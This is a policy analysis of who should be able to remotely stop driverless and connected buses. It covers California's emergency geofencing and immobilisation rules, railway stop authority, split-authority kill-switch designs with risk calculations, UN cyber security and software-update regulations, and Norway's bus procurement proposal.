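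The person who answers the emergency phone line that California now requires must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Officials standing next to the vehicle must also be able to reach a remote operator within 30 seconds through a voice device on board. If the vehicle has an override system, police and firefighters must have access to it so that they can immobilise or move the vehicle themselves. The law doesn't require every vehicle to have such a system, and an officer beside a stalled shuttle without one still depends on the remote operator.

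Under the law, an official can close an area by issuing an *emergency geofencing message*. The official identifies a place, such as a junction or a street address, and specifies how long vehicles must stay away. The manufacturer then has two minutes to tell its fleet to leave or avoid the area. This gives San Francisco's emergency departments what Waymo had declined to promise them in March 2026.

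The California Department of Motor Vehicles' announcement *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the result as a zone that vehicles must leave and may not enter. The two-minute limit applies to sending the order, not clearing the zone. A vehicle at 40 km/h covers about 1.3 km in that time, so it could enter the zone before it receives the order. A vehicle stuck behind a fire engine may not be able to leave at all.

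Dispatchers, police officers and first responders can all send these messages, using any common means of communication. That makes the system quick to set up, but the section doesn't specify how a manufacturer should check that a message is genuine. It gives the manufacturer 30 business days to make arrangements with an official who wants to start sending messages, and the two could use that time to agree on a way to verify them. Without one, a false message could clear a district of driverless buses, much as false radio signals stopped Polish trains.

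An official also has to reach each manufacturer separately. If three companies run vehicles in a city, closing one street takes three messages.

### Do California's rules reach buses?

California's rules cover small driverless buses, but full-size ones aren't allowed on the state's roads. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* allows heavy automated passenger vehicles only if they weigh less than 14,001 pounds (about 6.35 tonnes) fully loaded and carry no more than 15 passengers, so Stavanger's bus would be far too big. A public body or a university must also run the vehicles or take part in running them.

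It is slightly unclear whether the rules on voice devices and override access apply to shuttles between 10,001 and 14,001 pounds. The statute exempts heavy commercial vehicles from these rules, but not passenger transportation vehicles. Justia's *CA Veh Code § 464* (2025) defines these as vehicles for more than ten people, including the driver, that require a driver with a special licence. A manufacturer might argue that a driverless shuttle doesn't fit this definition. The argument is weak, because section 38751 covers only vehicles with no human operator on board, so the special rule for passenger vehicles would then never apply.

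California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires manufacturers to certify the phone line, the voice device and the response to geofencing messages, but only for vehicles under 10,001 pounds. A heavier shuttle must still meet the statute, but its manufacturer doesn't have to include these items in that certification.

Whatever the vehicle's weight, its remote staff must be able to immobilise it and bring it to a controlled stop "in its current travel path". This is a fairly low standard, because it allows a stop in a traffic lane. The staff need a driving licence, and the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that the DMV confirmed that foreign licences count. They don't have to be in the United States, so someone in another country may carry out a San Francisco firefighter's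 order.

### What happened when California used its powers

Until April 2026, the DMV's only formal options were to suspend or revoke a company's permit. In August 2023, cars from the robotaxi company Cruise froze at junctions and blocked emergency crews. The DMV didn't want to shut the company down, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet, according to the California State Assembly paper. That October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 6 m, and the company faced claims that it had misrepresented the crash. Cruise then lost its driverless permits.

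The new rules let the DMV restrict a fleet's size, area or operating hours, or require a person on board. It must normally give 30 days' notice before restricting a commercial permit, but it can act immediately if there is an "imminent hazard", which roughly means that someone is likely to be severely injured before an investigation can finish. The company can ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request, but the restriction remains in force while the company waits.

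The DMV used this power on 17 November 2026, when it ordered Waymo off California's freeways. Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that the company then stopped using freeways across the United States. Waymo had been driving on freeways in five areas, only two of which, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County, are in California.

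Waymo controlled where its cars went and applied the order itself, even in places where the DMV has no authority, so no official had to touch a car. This shows how effective a regulator's order can be when the company cooperates and its systems work. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if an intruder controlled the fleet.

Fines may also make companies respond faster. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reported in October on a new rule that penalises companies whose vehicles are in the way for more than 30 minutes. The 40-minute ambulance delay during the San Francisco power cut would exceed that limit. But half an hour is a very long time at a fire, so the fine is better suited to punishing long delays than to getting vehicles moved quickly.

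California's records also have a gap. Manufacturers must report every month on vehicles that became immobilised, including the time and place, how long each vehicle stood there, how it got moving again, and whether it blocked emergency crews or stood on rail tracks. These reports cover only vehicles that a person had to retrieve or drive away, so at most about 64 of Waymo's 1,593 long stops during the power cut would probably count. The required details also don't include who ordered the stop, so an investigator would need the company's own logs to find out whether a firefighter, a remote operator or an intruder had caused it.

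### What the UN regulation adds

The UN regulation on automated driving systems requires automated vehicles to be able to respond to people who direct traffic, such as police officers, but it will not give governments a remote switch.

A British proposal from April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would explain how manufacturers can meet this requirement. The driving system should have ways to detect and respond to such instructions. A manufacturer could also let the official drive the vehicle, or use remote intervention, in which the company's staff carry out the official's instruction. Remote intervention would therefore be optional.

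The rules were not yet binding in early December 2026. They appear in the United Nations notice as draft Regulation No. 185, and countries can object until about 30 January 2027. If too few object to block it, the regulation enters into force on the day it counts as adopted. Countries that reject it won't have to apply it. The United States isn't a party to the underlying agreement, so California's rules will continue to apply either way.

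### Railways: the track manager can stop everyone's trains

On Europe's main railways, one organisation often manages the track while others run the trains. In Poland, for example, PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe manages most of the network, and companies such as Koleje Dolnośląskie run trains on it. The track manager's signallers can withdraw a train's permission to move, or send an emergency stop order where the equipment allows, without asking the train's owner.

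A train operator can tell its own drivers to stop, or take its trains out of service, but a separate organisation, the *infrastructure manager*, controls the signals. If a person is on the line, police can contact the infrastructure manager, whose signallers can stop every company's trains on that stretch. A fire officer in California has no equivalent organisation to contact about driverless vehicles, because the road authority can close a street but has no technical connection to the vehicles on it.

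A *national safety authority* supervises both the infrastructure manager and the train operators. Under the EU's 2016 railway safety directive, it can immediately restrict or suspend operations if it finds a serious safety risk, much as the DMV did with Waymo. It does not work from the control room, so the companies have to carry out its decision.

The directive doesn't cover metros, which fall under national or local rules. A single company often runs both the track and the trains, so one control room can stop everything. Authority is therefore clearer than on a main line, but no second organisation can stop the trains if the control room fails.

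### Who can stop what

No outside regulator or police force in these jurisdictions is known to have a direct remote switch. California comes closest on the road, because police and firefighters can immobilise some vehicles themselves, but only when standing next to them. On railways, the infrastructure manager is often state-owned and has a remote switch, but uses it as part of running the railway.

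All of these rules concern designed stops, not the latent stops that a vendor may have.

| System | Who can technically stop the vehicle | Who can order a stop or restrict the service | Record of the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Technical supervisor and passengers | Police at the roadside; approval authorities can end the service | Owner stores deactivations and outside commands |
| Britain | Not yet settled, probably the licensed operator | Police at the roadside and ministers, once their powers are in force | Mostly left to future regulations and permits |
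| California | Manufacturer's remote staff; police and firefighters on the spot if there is an override | Emergency officials; the DMV can restrict or suspend permits | Monthly report if a person had to move the vehicle, without naming who ordered the stop |
| UN Regulation No. 185, not yet in force | Left to the manufacturer's design | Police and others directing traffic | Depends on the final rules and national law |
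| Main railways in the EU | Infrastructure manager, and the train operator for its own trains | Emergency services through the infrastructure manager; the safety authority can suspend operations | Signalling logs and recorders on the train |
| Driverless metros | The metro's control room | Emergency services through the control room; the regulator can suspend operations | Control room and train logs |

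## Should a government agency hold the control instead of the vendor?

A government agency probably shouldn't hold the control by itself. An agency has no commercial reason to keep a dangerous fleet running, but it usually can't see the road, and a single switch that could stop every fleet in a country would be a very valuable target for attackers. It seems better to let the operator stop a single bus and to require two separate bodies to agree before anyone stops a whole fleet. Neither arrangement achieves much if the vendor can still change the software behind the switch without anyone else's consent. Most of the evidence comes from private cars with drivers, because no country is known to have given an agency a remote switch for driverless buses.

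### Five possible holders

Suppose a vendor's engineers discover at 8 a.m. on a weekday that their latest software occasionally makes a bus swerve left. Somebody then has to decide whether to stop the 300 driverless buses running that software in one city, most of them full.

The vendor understands the fault best and may be able to reach every bus within seconds, but it knows little about what is happening around each one. It also loses money and reputation by admitting the problem. If it is based abroad, the government there may be able to give it orders. A vendor as large as Yutong could also be a bigger target than most national agencies, even if many of its buses don't accept remote updates. RSIS puts the number of Yutong buses at about 110,000 in 130 countries.

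The operator can see the buses on its screens and knows which are about to enter a tunnel. It can act quickly, but it may not have the expertise to judge the vendor's warning, and it usually loses income when the buses stop. A foreign state may also influence the operator through its owners. Keolis, for example, runs public transport in several countries and belongs mainly to the French state railway, SNCF.

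A transit authority has less money at stake than the vendor and answers to local politicians, who hear from angry passengers quickly. It may oversee several operators, so it can see how a stop would affect the rest of the network. A national agency can notice when three cities report the same kind of swerve, but it knows the least about local conditions.

In the fifth arrangement, several of these bodies share the authority.

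| Holder | Speed | Knowledge of the situation | Conflict of interest | Exposure to foreign pressure | Accountability | Attractiveness to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Seconds, once it decides | Best on software, poor on the road | High | High if based abroad | Contracts and vehicle approval | Very high if it serves many countries |
| Operator | Seconds | Best on the road | Medium, because of lost income | Depends on its owners | Contract and permit | Moderate |
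| Transit authority | Minutes, unless it staffs a control room | Good on the whole network | Fairly low | Low | Local politicians and voters | Moderate to high |
| Government agency | Minutes or longer | Good on faults shared by several cities | Political, not commercial | Low, unless a foreign supplier runs its system | Courts and parliament, limited by secrecy | High |
| Split authority | Slower if holders must agree | Good if they share information | Holders can check each other | Low if no state controls enough of them | Unclear unless records name each holder | Lower if an attacker needs two of them |

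### Why take the switch away from the vendor?

A vendor pays much of the cost of stopping its fleet, but often only part of the cost of a crash. Suppose stopping the 300 buses for a day costs the vendor €200,000 and passengers another €100,000 in lost time. If the buses keep running, there is a 1% chance of a crash that does €50 million of harm, of which the vendor would pay €10 million.

Stopping the buses would cost the vendor €200,000 and avoid an expected loss to it of only €100,000 (1% of €10 million), so the vendor has a financial reason to keep them running. Stopping them would cost everyone together €300,000 but avoid an expected loss of €500,000, so an agency that counted all the costs would stop the buses.

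These figures are invented, and a real vendor might have more to lose. Cruise lost its driverless permits after one serious crash. Waymo voluntarily suspended its San Francisco service during the 2025 power cut, but not until about 55 minutes after requests for help began to surge. The difficulty of judging the situation may have contributed more to that delay than money did.

An agency can have the opposite incentive and may stop the buses too readily. The public will blame it for a crash it failed to prevent, but it doesn't lose fares when the buses stop.

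A vendor may also go bankrupt. Local Motors, the American maker of the Olli driverless shuttle, closed in January 2022, and its French competitor Navya went into receivership a year later. A failing vendor may have no night staff to respond to an emergency and no money to keep its servers running. This is a good reason for a second organization to hold the control as well, but the operator could fill that role just as well as a government agency.

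The third argument is that the vendor may answer to another state. RSIS points out that the Chinese government partly owns Yutong, and argues that a hostile power could disable public transport before an attack or threaten to do so to get its way. RSIS recommends laws that force manufacturers to disclose their remote access and restrict it where necessary, along with tests like Ruter's, but it doesn't propose a government-held switch.

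That is the more sensible response, because the danger in this case is an unwanted stop, and giving an agency a stop button doesn't prevent one. An agency's button helps only when buses should stop and the vendor won't or can't stop them.

### A police switch for every car

European police forces came close to advocating a state-held switch in 2014. The European Network of Law Enforcement Technology Services (ENLETS), in which 26 EU countries took part, planned to develop a technical standard for remotely stopping cars. Statewatch's *New police cooperation plan includes surveillance, intelligence-gathering and remote vehicle stopping technology* (2014) reports that the network wanted a standard that could be built into every car entering the European market. It aimed to end dangerous high-speed chases and make tyre spikes unnecessary, according to *David Davis comments on EU’s secret plan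 to fit ‘remote stopping’ devices*, a page on the British Conservative MP's website.

Car chases are probably the best case for giving police a kill switch, because a fleeing driver won't stop voluntarily and the officers behind can see the car. In the United States, General Motors offered a similar capability through its OnStar service. Police who had a stolen car in view could ask OnStar to slow it down, so the company kept control of the switch but relied on officers to tell it what was happening on the road. Police would rarely need to chase a driverless bus, and the company that supervises it can normally stop it on request.

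Tony Bunyan, then director of the civil liberties group Statewatch, wanted evidence that there was a problem to solve, and then guidelines on how police would use the technology. Two members of the European Parliament objected more strongly. Patricia van der Kammen asked whether such devices would be a gross violation of privacy, and Diane Dodds wanted the European Commission to promise to oppose them.

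The Commission replied on 1 April 2014 that it was not aware of the plans and was not working on any such initiative, according to *Anfragen zur schriftlichen Beantwortung mit Antwort* (2014) in the EU's official journal. Yet in 2012 it had awarded ENLETS €587,000 for the project that later listed remote stopping among its subjects, Statewatch reports. It gave the network another €500,000 for 2015, according to Statewatch's *EU funding for network developing surveillance, intelligence-gathering and remote vehicle stopping tools*.

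The Commission may have meant only that it wasn't drafting a law. Even so, elected representatives who asked about a power to stop every new car couldn't get a useful answer from the institution helping to pay for the research. Parliament can hold government to account only if somebody in government knows about the plan and admits to it. A committee of national officials had endorsed the work programme the previous December, though without obliging any country to take part. No such standard is known to have become compulsory for new cars in the EU.

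Many drivers cared about who would hold the switch. In a British poll for an insurance website, 46% worried that police could abuse the power and 47% that it could lead to a "Big Brother state", according to Statewatch's *Police push ahead with remote vehicle stopping technology despite "Big Brother" concerns*. But 48% would support the technology if they could activate it themselves after a theft. Bus passengers might answer differently, since they neither own nor control the bus.

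### One switch for many fleets

In early 2010, somebody disabled more than 100 cars in Austin, Texas, over the internet. A dealership had fitted the cars with devices that could keep them from starting if buyers fell behind on payments. The dealership at first thought the cars had mechanical problems. Some owners had to call tow trucks and missed work without pay. Police arrested a 20-year-old former employee and said he had used an ex-colleague's password (Carlton, *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*, 2010).

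The dealership had already closed the man's own account when it laid him off. He allegedly began by looking up particular customers, then found a list of all 1,100 whose cars had the device and started working through it alphabetically, according to a Wired report that the security expert Schneier quoted in *Disabling Cars by Remote Control* (2010). The trouble ended only when the dealership reset its passwords, according to The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010).

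The switch belonged to a car dealer, so the case isn't evidence that agencies are especially careless. But an agency would have the same weak point on a larger scale, because it needs officers on duty day and night, all with access. If each of 50 officers has a 0.1% chance per year of losing control of an account, the chance that at least one does is almost 5%, compared with about 1% for ten officers.

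In *Remote kill switches meant to secure cars could create new risks*, Woods warned that somebody could use immobilisers to disable large numbers of cars, blocking roads and deliveries of food and fuel. Woods, then a security specialist at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, wrote this after researchers found guessable default passwords in two such products. Most devices on the market share the same basic design, so a weakness in one may exist in many others.

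Suppose that ten cities have 300 driverless buses each. If each city's operator holds its own switch, with an independent 2% chance of compromise per year, there is an 18% chance that an intruder gains control of at least one fleet, but only a 1.6% chance of two or more. If an agency holds one switch for all ten cities, with the same 2% risk, a compromise is much less likely, but it would affect all 3,000 buses at once.

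Under either arrangement, intruders gain the power to stop an average of 60 buses a year. The single switch is still worse, because neighbouring cities can't lend each other recovery trucks when all of them need their own. A switch that controls more buses also attracts more capable attackers, so the agency's risk may rise above 2%. An agency may be able to afford much better security than a small bus company, but that security would have to outweigh both disadvantages to make the agency the safer choice.

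An official in a national control centre is also badly placed to choose when to stop a vehicle, because a bus in a tunnel and a bus at the kerb may look the same on a map. The agency could ask for live video from every bus, but that would also let it watch every passenger.

Governments may use a kill switch for purposes other than safety. In 2019, Hong Kong's metro operator closed stations near protests, and in 2020 the authorities in Minsk closed central metro stations during demonstrations. Neither needed a remote kill switch, so denying an agency control of one wouldn't prevent such closures. But a switch would make restrictions quicker to impose and easier to disguise. For example, an agency could stop the buses heading towards a march and blame a software fault.

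Driverless vehicles also remove employees who might refuse to cooperate. In 2020, the union representing New York bus drivers told its members not to drive arrested protesters for the police. Without a driver, any refusal on grounds of conscience has to come from the people who approve the order.

### What the American "kill switch" law doesn't require

In the United States, the phrase "kill switch" has become attached to Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act (2021), which requires the road safety regulator, NHTSA, to mandate technology in new passenger vehicles that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. The law doesn't call for remote control. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) quotes the legal definition, which describes a system that monitors the driver and intervenes, with no mention of a command from outside. That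 definition doesn't fit a driverless bus, which has no driver to monitor.

The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026) says the law doesn't authorise the government, the police or anyone else to shut down a car remotely. MADD fought for the law, so it isn't neutral, but the definition supports this claim. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* also rejects the idea of a government-controlled switch.

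Nearly 200 Texas activists asked Senator Ted Cruz to have the requirement repealed, partly because disabled cars could litter the roads (Roberts, 2026, *‘Kill Switch’ Drunk Driving Prevention Technology Raises Concerns for Grassroots Activists*). Joseph Lazzarotti, a lawyer who specialises in cyber security, noted that the law doesn't settle who may receive the data about drivers. In his article, he also raised the possibility of a cyberattack on a whole fleet.

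That last concern deserves more attention than the slogan. MADD lists things the law doesn't authorise, but the law doesn't necessarily forbid them. A carmaker could connect the detection system to the car's telematics unit and update it over the air. Anyone who could change that software might then be able to stop sober drivers' cars from moving. The law wouldn't have created a government switch, but the carmaker would have another latent way to stop the car.

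The argument is about a rule that NHTSA had not issued by late October 2026, as Fix wrote in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026). In January, the House voted 268 to 164 against an amendment to defund the rule, according to Hoodline (2026). In June, the House Appropriations Committee approved a similar amendment, and in July Representative Scott Perry was pushing a bill to repeal the requirement, as McGreevy reported in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'* (2026).

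NHTSA's main difficulty is accuracy. It told Congress that even a system that is right 99.9% of the time could make millions to tens of millions of mistakes a year. That may be an underestimate, because the agency cites 227 billion car trips a year, and one mistake per thousand trips would add up to 227 million mistakes. It also warns that stopping a moving car in its lane could have serious unintended consequences.

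An agency that wants to stop buses automatically, for instance whenever software detects a possible intruder, has to account for false alarms. If 200 buses make 30 trips a day each and the software raises a false alarm on 0.1% of trips, it causes six unnecessary stops a day. A person should therefore confirm each alarm before it stops a bus, unless the danger is immediate.

MADD defends the law by saying that it gives nobody a remote switch, not by arguing that the government should have one. A U.S. agency that wanted a switch for driverless buses would probably meet strong resistance, even if it wanted the switch only for safety.

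### A button that the vendor can undo

Suppose an agency can sign stop orders with its own secret key, and the safety controller in every bus accepts them. On Monday, the agency sends a test order and a bus stops. On Tuesday, the vendor sends out a validly signed update that makes the controllers ignore the agency's orders. On Wednesday, the agency orders an emergency stop, but the buses keep driving.

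Giving a government agency a stop button doesn't remove the vendor's access to the battery controller, so the vendor can still use any latent stop it had before. Moving the button without taking control of the software updates therefore leaves the vendor about as powerful as before and adds another organisation that an intruder could exploit.

In ordinary times, the next test would probably reveal the change, and the vendor could lose its permits. That risk wouldn't deter an intruder or a hostile government, the threats a country would most want its own switch to guard against.

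An agency's stop button therefore needs a second signature on updates to the safety, brake and battery controllers to protect it. Singapore's transport authority approves every update to the city's buses with drivers. It isn't known to have a stop button, but its control over updates probably protects it better against a hostile vendor than a button would.

The agency could provide that signature itself if it had engineers or a laboratory to examine the software. But it could then block urgent fixes as well as stop buses, so it may be better to give the two powers to different bodies.

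### Splitting the authority

Suppose that the operator, the transit authority and a government agency each have a 2% chance per year of being compromised, and that each has a 5% chance of being unreachable when a stop is needed. If these risks are independent, the results depend on how many holders must approve an order:

| Who must approve a stop | Chance per year that intruders can order one | Chance that a necessary stop fails |
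|---|---|---|
| One sole holder | 2% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 5.9% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.12% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0008% | 14% |

If any one of three holders can order a stop, the probability that an intruder can trigger one is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, and the probability that a necessary stop fails is 0.05³, or about 0.01%. If two must agree, an intruder has to compromise at least two holders, which has a probability of 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or 0.12%. The same calculation with 5% instead of 2% gives the 0.7% chance that a necessary stop fails.

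The 0.12% figure is probably slightly too high, because it counts two break-ins in the same year even if the first holder has recovered before the second is broken into.

Requiring approval from two of three holders beats having a sole holder on both measures, but it takes longer. If the second holder needs a minute to understand the request, a bus travelling at 40 km/h goes another 667 m, which is too far if a passenger is trapped in a door. One holder's approval should therefore be enough to stop a single bus. The operator would normally give the order, and the other two holders could step in if nobody at the operator answers. The 5.9% risk of compromise is tolerable if an intruder can stop only one bus and the bus brakes gently.

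When an order would stop a whole fleet rather than a single bus, preventing forgery matters more than speed. A forged order could stop 300 buses, while an extra minute's delay usually matters less, especially if the buses will continue to the next stop anyway. Two holders of the control should therefore have to agree to a fleet-wide stop. If the second can't be reached, the operator can still stop the most dangerous buses one by one.

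That fallback creates a loophole, because an intruder could work through a list of vehicles without a fleet command, as the one in Austin did. To prevent this, the operator can keep its signing key in a sealed device that signs no more than, say, five stop orders in ten minutes unless a second holder approves more. An intruder with a stolen password would then need ten hours to stop 300 buses, which gives staff time to notice. But the limit would also slow the operator's genuine orders in an emergency.

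All of these figures get much worse if the holders share a supplier. Suppose half of each holder's 2% risk comes from control software that all three buy from the same company, so one corrupted update compromises all three. The chance that intruders can order a fleet stop then rises from 0.12% to just over 1%.

Shared connections similarly reduce reliability. All three holders may have to reach the bus through the same telematics unit. If that unit is out of contact 1% of the time, a necessary stop fails at least 1% of the time, even if any one of the three can order it. That is 80 times the 0.01% in the table. The holders need different software, and the bus should ideally have a second way to receive orders.

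The same government can also control more than one of the holders. In Stavanger, the Norwegian state owns the operator, Vy, and runs the Public Roads Administration, while the county owns the transit authority, Kolumbus. If approval from any two of the three were enough to stop the fleet, the two state-controlled bodies could do it without the county. That may be acceptable in Norway, but in a country where the government might want to stop people from reaching a protest, at least one of the two approvals should come from a body the government doesn't control.

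The vendor shouldn't count as one of the three. It may already have a latent stop, and if it can update the buses alone, it can bypass the vote. It should have a duty to warn the three immediately when it finds a dangerous fault and give them the evidence they need to decide. In the example of the swerving buses, the agency and the transit authority could then order a stop even if the operator hesitated.

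### Rules for using the switch

A law that permits a stop "in the interests of public safety" could cover almost anything, including a demonstration. Written grounds should be narrower. For a fleet stop, they could require evidence of a dangerous fault, an intruder or a physical danger such as a flood on the route. The order should name the grounds, the vehicles and the area. Officials who only need to keep buses out of a street can close it instead.

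A fleet stop should expire after perhaps two hours unless two holders renew it. The buses should stay latched when the order expires, but the operator can then check and release each one. This limits how long an agency, or an intruder using its account, can keep a city's buses off the road without a renewal.

Logs should record which person gave an order, not just which account was used. In Austin, the account used for the sabotage belonged to someone else, and police had to trace the activity to the suspect's computer. Giving each officer a personal security key would make it easier to identify who gave an order, and would make a stolen password much less useful. Woods suggested that the US government help to standardise data recorders that protect privacy. When a bus is stopped, investigators need the order, the grounds for it and the names of everyone who approved it, but rarely the passengers'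 names.

Regular drills are the only good way to find out whether the 5% in the calculation is realistic. A holder that is unreachable 5% of the time still has a 36% chance of answering all of 20 test calls, so a few successful drills are weak evidence. With 52 weekly drills, that chance falls to 7%. Some drills should take place at night and on public holidays, and some should use an empty bus on the road, because answering the phone doesn't show that the order reaches the brakes.

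After every fleet stop, a body that took no part in it should review the decision and publish the main facts: who ordered the stop, on what grounds, how many buses it affected and whether anyone was hurt. It can leave out technical details that would help an attacker. It should also review cases where a holder refused to approve a stop, because these may show that the written grounds are too narrow or that somebody tried to misuse the power.

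Finally, the law has to settle who pays for a wrongful stop. domain-b's *Secret EU plan to let police stop cars remotely* (2014) reports that critics of the European police plan asked whether the government would be liable if a remote stop caused a collision. If the agency never has to pay, it may stop buses too easily. But if its officials can be sued over every minor injury, it may hesitate for the same reason as the vendor.

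One solution is to compensate injured passengers from a common fund without making them prove who was at fault. The fund could then recover the money from the holder of the control if it acted carelessly or outside the written grounds. The same should apply if the holder ignored clear evidence that a stop was needed, because otherwise doing nothing would always be the cheaper choice.

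## Do approval rules, purchasing rules and supplier bans reduce the risk?

Approval rules make buses harder for outsiders to attack, but they do little against a maker that misuses its own access. Buying from several makers makes it less likely that most of a fleet will stop at once, unless their buses share a vulnerable component. A ban on one country's makers removes their direct access to new buses, but it takes many years to cover the whole fleet and can miss parts and software from that country. Contract terms that give the operator control over updates would probably reduce the risk more, and they can apply to every maker. Nearly all the evidence concerns electric buses with drivers.

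### What a maker has to prove

In Europe and several other markets, UN Regulation 155 covers vehicle cyber security and UN Regulation 156 covers vehicle software updates. Countries that apply these regulations generally accept each other's approvals.

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires two approvals. An authority first examines the maker's *cyber security management system*, the processes the maker uses to find risks, watch for attacks and respond to them. The maker signs a declaration that these processes exist and that it will maintain them. It then receives a certificate that lasts up to three years.

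The authority then decides whether to approve each vehicle model. The maker has to identify the model's critical parts, assess the risks, add protections and test them. The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle, alone or with the maker, focusing on the risks rated high in the assessment. It must refuse approval if it doesn't get enough information, even if the maker says the missing information is a trade secret. After approval, the maker must report at least once a year on attacks and on whether its protections still work.

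Older models may have had to meet a weaker requirement. If a model was approved before July 2024 and its maker couldn't have developed it under the certified processes, the maker only had to show that it had considered cyber security adequately.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) adds a similar certificate for how a maker manages updates. The maker must record information about each update, carry it out safely and inform the user, according to a presentation by Zastrow (2021) of the carmaker Stellantis. An identification number links the software to the vehicle's approval. The certification company UL explains that the vehicle must be able to return to its previous state if an update fails. The regulation allows putting the vehicle into a safe state instead, which for a bus could mean staying parked.

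### Why the rules assume an honest maker

Regulation 155 has a long list of threats that the maker must consider, including employees who abuse their access to a server, theft of the keys that sign updates, and parts designed to enable an attack. The list doesn't include the maker disabling its own vehicles, whether by choice or on its government's orders.

A maker that wanted to keep a hidden way of disconnecting a bus's battery could leave it out of the risk assessment, which the maker itself writes. An authority that concentrates on the high risks in that assessment may then never examine the battery controller. The maker could also get approval for a bus without the function and add it two years later in a signed update. Regulation 156 would require a record of that update, but the maker would write the record.

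Only vehicle makers can obtain approval under Regulation 155, and they must pass security requirements on to their suppliers, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. This works if the maker wants to catch a careless supplier, but it doesn't protect against a maker and supplier working together.

An authority that discovers a hidden function can withdraw the maker's certificate and eventually the model's approval. The threat of losing sales is a deterrent in ordinary times. But the maker would keep its signing keys, so buses already on the road would still accept its updates.

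A bus maker's documents can also pass a review even if its buses have a worrying connection to their controls. The consultancy EY reviewed buses for Movia, the Danish transit authority, and found that Yutong's documents fully matched its criteria for software updates. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* reports that EY used questionnaires and documents and didn't test any buses. Ruter's test in Norway found a mobile connection to a Yutong bus's power controls.

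Another gap appears as buses age, because a city bus can easily outlast the production of its model. The maker's duties under Regulation 155 continue until the last vehicle of the model leaves the road, but a UN document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs raises the question of which authority such duties are owed to once production has ended.

The regulation allows national laws on who may access a vehicle's functions. A country might therefore be able to require the operator's consent for every update, although other European rules could limit this.

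The comparable document for railways is CLC/TS 50701, a European technical specification that adapts industrial control security standards to rail. Engineers using it divide trains and trackside equipment into zones and decide how capable an attacker each zone must withstand. A buyer can write these requirements into its contract. But the specification doesn't require the buyer to read the firmware, so following it might not have revealed locks like those researchers reported in Newag's trains.

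### Norway's proposal

Norway wants to influence which buses its counties buy. On 19 August 2026, its transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) opened a consultation on *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026). The Norwegian Public Roads Administration estimates that by 2033, without new measures, about 60% of the country's buses could come from countries that have no security cooperation with Norway. The ministry's main example of such a country is China.

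Oslo is still well below that level. Ruter has 1,401 buses in Oslo and the surrounding county. Of these, 305 (22%) came from China, and another 76 are on order, according to Tu.no's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo*.

The ministry considers it unlikely that Chinese actors would carry out a direct cyberattack on their own country's vehicle brands. It is more concerned about dependence on a dominant supplier. An attack by anyone on that supplier could stop a large part of the fleet, and the supplier could withhold parts or maintenance during a political crisis. These risks are a reason to buy from several makers even without proof that Chinese buses contain a kill switch.

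The proposed guidance would advise counties to get a substantial share of their buses from countries that cooperate with Norway on security, spread purchases over several makers and countries, and consider whether critical parts might become unavailable. The ministry also asked whether it should cap the share of buses from other countries and whether the cap should differ between regions.

Guidance alone may not change much. Norwegian buyers can already set security requirements and reject suppliers that threaten national security, but the ministry has information that counties seldom do so. Sylvi Listhaug, leader of the opposition Progress Party, wants binding rules (Solberg, 2026, *Krever strengere regler for kinesiske busser*).

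The ministry's other proposal would relax the rule that Norwegian public buyers must generally choose zero-emission city buses, with an exception for biogas. Buyers could depart from the rule when security or emergency preparedness requires it. They should first look for electric buses from partner countries, and consider other buses only if these are technically unsuitable or much more expensive. The European minimum is less strict. It requires 65% of Norway's new public city buses to be "clean" from 2026 to 2030, and half of that share can be buses that run on fuels such as biogas.

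Transport minister Jon-Ivar Nygård thinks counties should buy diesel buses rather than depend on Chinese electric ones, according to *Firer på miljøkrav av hensyn til sikkerheten* (Danbolt, 2026). In Tu.no's *Alternativet til kinesiske elbusser trenger ikke være fossil diesel* (2026), the head of the fuel industry association Drivkraft Norge recommended biofuel, which would benefit the association's members. But the ministry points out that the weakness is common to modern buses and doesn't come from electric motors. A new diesel bus can also receive updates over the air, so the exemption from environmental requirements helps mainly by giving buyers more manufacturers to choose from.

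The consultation closed on 19 November 2026, the date given in Tu.no's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026). No decision was known by early December, and Norway had not banned Chinese buses. The ministry is also studying technical protections, but it considers action on concentration necessary whatever the results, because buses stay in service for years and hidden software weaknesses are hard to find.

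### What spreading the fleet achieves

Using several suppliers can reduce the share of buses that a single failure would stop. Yutong made 262 of the 613 electric buses in Movia's weekday timetable, so a failure that stopped every Yutong bus would remove 43% of them. If four makers each supplied a quarter of the buses, a failure that stopped all of one maker's buses would remove 25%.

Suppose each maker has a 1% chance per year of a failure that stops all its buses. Except in the last row, the failures are independent:

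| Fleet | Chance per year of any such failure | Most buses lost to one failure | Chance per year of losing more than 40% | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One maker | 1% | 100% | 1% | 1% of the fleet |
| Movia's eight makers | 7.7% | 43% | 1% | 1% of the fleet |
| Four equal makers | 3.9% | 25% | 0.06% | 1% of the fleet |
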